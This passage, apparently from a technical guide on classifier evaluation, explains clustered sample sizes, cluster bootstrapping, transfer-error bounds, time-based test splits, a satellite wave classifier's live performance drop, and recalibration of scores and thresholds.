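| 300 senders, 10 messages each | 3,000 | 1,071 |
| One sender with 1,550 messages, 29 with 50 each | 3,000 | 18 |

Collecting ten times as many messages from the same senders barely improves the test, while spreading 3,000 messages over ten times as many senders makes it much more informative. In the last row, m is the average number of messages per sender, weighted by messages, which is 825. Using the ordinary average, which is still 100, would wrongly give 144 again. Collections like the hateful tweets, where one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets, are closer to the last row than to the first.

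Testers rarely know ρ precisely. Baygin and colleagues calculate that 600 brain-wave segments, 20 from each person, are equivalent to about 48 independent ones if ρ is 0.6, but they consider it safer to use the number of people as the sample size. Counting senders in the same way would give the spam filter a sample size of 30, the value the formula gives when ρ is 1.

The correlation also differs between measures on the same data. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines when language models name individuals, using 120 prompts with 20 answers each. For its main outcome, ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. For the mix of sources that the models cited, ignoring which answers shared a prompt made the intervals about a third too narrow, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.07.

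Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that, for sensitivity, n counts only the positive examples. If only 12 of the 30 senders sent spam, the estimate of the filter's sensitivity depends on those 12, while the estimate of its specificity may depend on the other 18.

### Resampling whole senders

A tester can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole senders, a method called the cluster bootstrap. With 30 test senders, she draws 30 at random with replacement. She includes all of a sender's messages once for each time the sender was drawn, then calculates accuracy, AUC or any other measure. She repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

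Suppose five senders each contribute 20 test messages, and the filter gets 20, 20, 19, 18 and 8 of them right, for an accuracy of 85%. If we resample by drawing five senders with replacement, one draw might include the last sender twice and the first sender three times, which gives 76%. Another might leave out the last sender and give 97%. Over all possible draws, the 95% interval runs from 62% to 99%. Resampling individual messages would give a narrower interval, about 78% to 92%, because nearly every draw would contain about 20 messages from the last sender.

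Resampling fails when the results don't vary. If the filter did well on all 30 senders, every draw would be perfect and the interval would have no width. The tester can instead count each sender as a success or a failure and use the Wilson interval, one of the methods that did better than the textbook formula in Anglin's simulations. With no failures among 30 senders, the interval for the share of senders the filter fails on still reaches 11%. For the AI-text detectors, two failures among 20 versions give an interval of 3% to 30%, and even that assumes versions from the same vendor are independent.

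Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples senders and then the messages within each sender. It was more accurate than resampling senders alone when each sender had written a moderate number of messages, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few. Intervals calculated from a formula need two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the small number of senders. With 10 senders, for example, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96.

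### Ten draws of newsletter companies

In the tracking-image study by Haupt and colleagues, the random forest's sensitivity varied widely across ten random draws of unseen companies: 77%, 81%, 82%, 86%, 96%, 99% three times and 100% twice. The draws can be treated as senders here. Resampling the ten figures with replacement gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 97% for the mean of 92%. The formula with the multiplier for ten results gives 85% to 99%, which is safer because ten figures give only a rough estimate of how much the draws vary.

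Both intervals are still too narrow, because the draws overlap. Each draw tests 30 of the same 300 companies, so two draws share three test companies on average, and their models share about 243 of their 270 training companies. A thousand draws would make the calculated interval tiny, even though the data would still come from only 300 companies. Dividing the companies into ten separate groups would test each company once. The tester could then calculate every company's sensitivity and resample the companies, although the ten models would still share much of their training data.

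The interval for the mean also doesn't describe what a particular user should expect. If someone drew an eleventh group from the same 300 companies, each of the eleven results would be equally likely to be the lowest, so the new sensitivity would have a 1 in 11 chance of being below 77%, the lowest of the first ten.

Comparisons between classifiers tested on the same companies can be more precise than the individual results, because a difficult group of companies usually hurts both. Gradient boosting and the forest differed by 0.1 percentage points on average. Subtracting one result from the other within each draw gives that difference a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with about 3.9 if the classifiers had used separate draws. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about models that answer the same prompts, where adjusting for clustering as if the prompts were different would make the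 comparison look less precise than it is.

### Forecasting the error on a new source

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to a source outside the data. Its sources, called domains, are 44 groups of participants in experiments on risk. Each participant stated the guaranteed sum of money they valued as much as a given gamble, and the models had to predict that sum.

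The method trains a model on one group, tests it on each of the others, and repeats this for every group. That gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these. To see what it guarantees, add the new group as a 45th. If all the groups come from the same population, the new prediction is equally likely to be any of the 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs of training and test groups. The analyst has seen 43/45 of those pairs, and the interval covers 90% of the ones seen, so it covers the new error with a probability of at least 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. In general,

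probability of covering the new error ≥ (2τ − 1)(n − r) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of sources, r is the number used to train each model, and τ is the upper percentile, here 0.95. More sources make the guarantee stronger. More examples from each source don't, although they may produce a better model.

The guarantee is weak for the designs that developers normally use. The guaranteed probability is 74% when a classifier is trained on one of ten senders, but 8% when it is trained on nine of them. For newsletter models trained on 270 of 300 companies, it is 9%. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who trains on every available source has none left to test on.

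The assumption that all sources come from one population also rules out trends over time, so the basic method suits out-of-universe tests better than out-of-time ones. Andrews and colleagues relax the assumption by letting each kind of source be up to Γ times more or less common when the classifier is used than in the data. This widens the interval and changes n + 1 in the formula to n + Γ². With Γ = 2, the 86% falls to 81%. The relaxed assumption still doesn't cover a kind of source that was impossible when the data were collected, such as a new tracking supplier with its own address format.

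Andrews and colleagues used the method to compare economic models of risk-taking with two black-box methods, a random forest and kernel regression. When training and test data came from the same group, each black-box method had a slightly lower error than the main economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. When the methods were tested on other groups, the upper limits of the black-box intervals were about twice those of the economic models. The intervals overlapped, so the black boxes did not always do worse. The forest's error was sometimes much higher than that of the leading economic model and rarely much lower.

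Thirty of the 44 groups came from one study of different countries, so they are less independent than they look. But the black boxes still transferred worse when Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 original papers as one source.

The black boxes seem to do worse than the economic models because the gambles are unfamiliar, which is a change in P(x), rather than because they overfit to the people in a group. In the study of 30 countries, nearly all the groups faced the same 28 gambles, and the two kinds of model had indistinguishable intervals for the error. When Andrews and colleagues instead trained on one gamble and tested on another, the economic models did much better. The black boxes did especially badly after training on one of three groups whose gambles all had the same prizes. Training on three groups at a time narrowed the gap.

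Simple models don't always transfer better. On tracking images from unseen companies, the random forest ranked images better than logistic regression did. But the experiments do support tuning on unseen sources, because settings chosen by cross-validation within the training group did worse on other groups than the software's defaults.

### Two cut dates one day apart

A later-period test has the same weakness as a test on few senders, because all its examples share one cut date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) shows how much that date can matter. CTR (click-through rate) is the share of displayed adverts that people click. The paper's models predict which displays led to a click, using data on 40 million displays over ten days in October 2014.

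Liu trained three models on 21 to 25 October and tested them on the 26th, then moved the training and test dates one day later. The table shows how much higher AUC was on a random split of the ten days than on each later day.

| Model | Tested on 26 October | Tested on 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.0135 | −0.0002 |
| DeepFM (neural network) | +0.0139 | +0.0008 |
| DCN-v2 (neural network) | +0.0141 | −0.0009 |

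Random splits would seem too optimistic to someone who tried only the first date and harmless to someone who tried only the second. Each test day had more than 2.5 million displays, too many for the difference to come from which displays happened to be included. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since the random split had 20% more than the first cut and only 1% more than the second.

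The second cut doesn't show that time is unimportant either. Two and three days later, the same models' AUCs were 0.009 to 0.019 below those on the random split. After the first cut, the gap over four test days ranged from −0.004 to +0.016. Even with millions of displays, a test on one day covers only that day, so it has the same limitation as testing a default model on a single year.

The effect of a time-based split also varies between datasets. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first posted in 2025) compared seven models that predict how far posts, papers and product promotions will spread, scoring them by the error in the predicted number of shares or citations. For citations of physics papers, the error was 38% to 151% higher on a time-ordered split than on a random one, and a different model had the lowest error. On Twitter, six of the seven models did slightly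 better on the time-ordered split. On the Chinese network Weibo and on promotions from the shopping site Taobao, four did better and three did worse.

One reason may be the length of the periods, which was five years for citations but two days for Twitter, one day for Taobao and one hour for Weibo. The two splits also define the task differently. The random split follows each item from its own start, while the time-ordered split uses the same calendar periods for all items, so some of the gap may not be due to leakage.

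Measuring how much the data changed would not have predicted these results. Peng and colleagues calculated a drift score from changes in the users, the items and the timing of activity. The score was highest for Twitter and Weibo, but error increased most on the citations. A stricter split does not always increase the error, either. When Peng and colleagues also removed shared users from the time-ordered split, the error on citations fell for six of the seven models. Removing those users changed which items were in the test, and the remaining items may have been easier to predict.

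Walk-forward testing gives results for several dates, and their spread is more informative than a narrow interval around any one result. Ten daily results count as at most ten independent trials, and probably fewer, because neighbouring days resemble each other and their models share most of their training data.

### A threshold that failed within ten days

*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) follows one classifier from testing into use. The classifier searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the surface of the sea and leave bands of rough and smooth water above. The experts who check the images it flags have little time, so the developers wanted high precision. They chose a threshold of 0.935 on tuning data, wrote it down, and then opened a sealed test set once.

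| | Sealed test | Later verdicts | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.933 |
| Precision | 92.7% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Harmless images flagged | 0.34% | 1.0% | about 4% |
| Images | 30,740 | 11,843 | 41,906 |

The second column covers images whose latest expert verdict came during a period of about ten days after the developers froze the dataset. AUC hardly changed, but the share of wave-free images flagged tripled. If 5% of images contained waves, the classifier would raise about 32 false alarms per 10,000 images at the first rate and 95 at the second. Pinelo and colleagues selected these images by the date of the verdict, not the date the satellite recorded them. Some may therefore be old images that experts had only just reviewed, and the change may partly reflect which images the experts chose to look at.

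The sealed test shared its locations with the training data. To test new places, Pinelo and colleagues used 736 of the later images, from areas that did not overlap with earlier ones, but only 20 of these contained waves. AUC was 0.986, though they consider 20 too few for reporting sensitivity or precision. If the classifier had caught 16 of the 20, for example, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 58% to 92%, and wider if several of the waves came from the same place.

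The classifier performed worse in live use, from 22 July to 28 August 2026, than the ten-day check had suggested. Sensitivity was 66.9%, down from 82.7% on the sealed set, and AUC also fell. Precision was almost the same as in the second column, but 19% of the reviewed images contained waves, against 5% in the other two tests. At a 5% base rate, the same error rates would give a precision of only 47%.

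That 47% is not a reliable estimate for all incoming images, because experts mostly review images that the classifier scores highly. Wave-free images with high scores are therefore probably over-represented, which would raise the measured share of false alarms and could explain some of the fall in AUC. Pinelo and colleagues plausibly conclude that the classifier had become worse at telling the two classes apart, but measuring how much worse would require a random sample of images.

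### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's scores without retraining the classifier. If only the base rate has changed, a formula is enough:

new odds = old odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)]

Here p is the predicted probability, the odds are p / (1 − p), and b₁ and b₂ are the base rates in training and in use. The wave service's previous classifier was trained on equal numbers of images with and without waves. If its scores were accurate probabilities for that mixture, a score of 0.5 in use would mean only a 5% chance of a wave, and a score of 0.95 would mean an even chance. This correction requires a good estimate of the new base rate but no retraining.

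When the scores have shifted, developers need newly labelled examples. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter logistic curve that converts old scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises, which is more flexible but needs more data. Neither method puts a lower-scoring example above a higher-scoring one, so AUC stays almost the same. In Liu's study, it changed by at most 0.0002.

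Recalibration can therefore correct a poorly set threshold, but it can't improve the classifier's ranking. Raising the previous wave classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut its false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193 and raised precision from 19% to 46%, but sensitivity fell from 96% to 82%. Recalibrating the scores could not have given higher precision at that sensitivity. A single adjustment also can't correct scores that are too high for one group of senders and too low for another. Those groups need separate thresholds, and a new sender has no labels to set one with.

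### Which fresh labels to collect

The number of labels needed depends on how the threshold is set. If a spam filter may flag at most 1% of legitimate mail, the developers need recent legitimate messages. With 1,000 independent messages, a threshold that flags ten could have a true false-positive rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If each sender contributes 100 messages and ρ is 0.2, the same precision requires 20,800 messages from 208 senders. Setting the threshold for a fixed sensitivity instead requires positive examples, which are usually harder to find.

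The labels should also cover a wide enough period. Liu recalibrated the advertising models before each test day using data from the preceding six hours, and measured the average gap between predicted and actual click rates. Recalibration reduced this gap by up to 61%, but increased it in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random seed used in training. In the worst case, which involved logistic regression, the gap more than doubled. The model had predicted too few clicks the previous evening, so recalibration raised its predictions, but the next day they would have been too high even without recalibration.

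Recalibrating on the preceding 12 hours worked much better. On the test days that allow a fair comparison, it did harm in 3 to 5 of 36 cases, compared with 13 to 17 using six hours and 9 to 11 using 24. A sample of 93,000 displays spread over the 12 hours achieved nearly as much as all 1.86 million, while 93,000 from a single hour achieved almost nothing, so the amount of data was not the main reason for the improvement. Liu suggests that the number of different hours may be the effective sample size, much as the number of senders is for a spam filter. The best period could easily differ elsewhere, since these results come from ten days of adverts in 2014.

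Liu flagged 25 of the 48 effects of recalibration as indistinguishable from the variation between training runs. Yet 20 of those 25 looked statistically significant when the test displays were resampled with the model held fixed, so confidence intervals would not have been enough to tell which effects were real.

Finally, the labels need to include examples that the classifier did not flag. A service that reviews only flagged images can count false alarms but not missed waves. Pinelo and colleagues could not correct for this because they selected images for review by fixed rules, which gave some images no chance of selection. They recommend adding a random element to the selection in future. Suppose experts review every flagged image and a random 1,000 of 50,000 unflagged ones, and find four waves in the unflagged sample. They would then estimate 200 missed waves in total, with a 95% interval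 of roughly 80 to 510. The developers can use some of these labels to reset the threshold, but they should keep the rest to test the new threshold.
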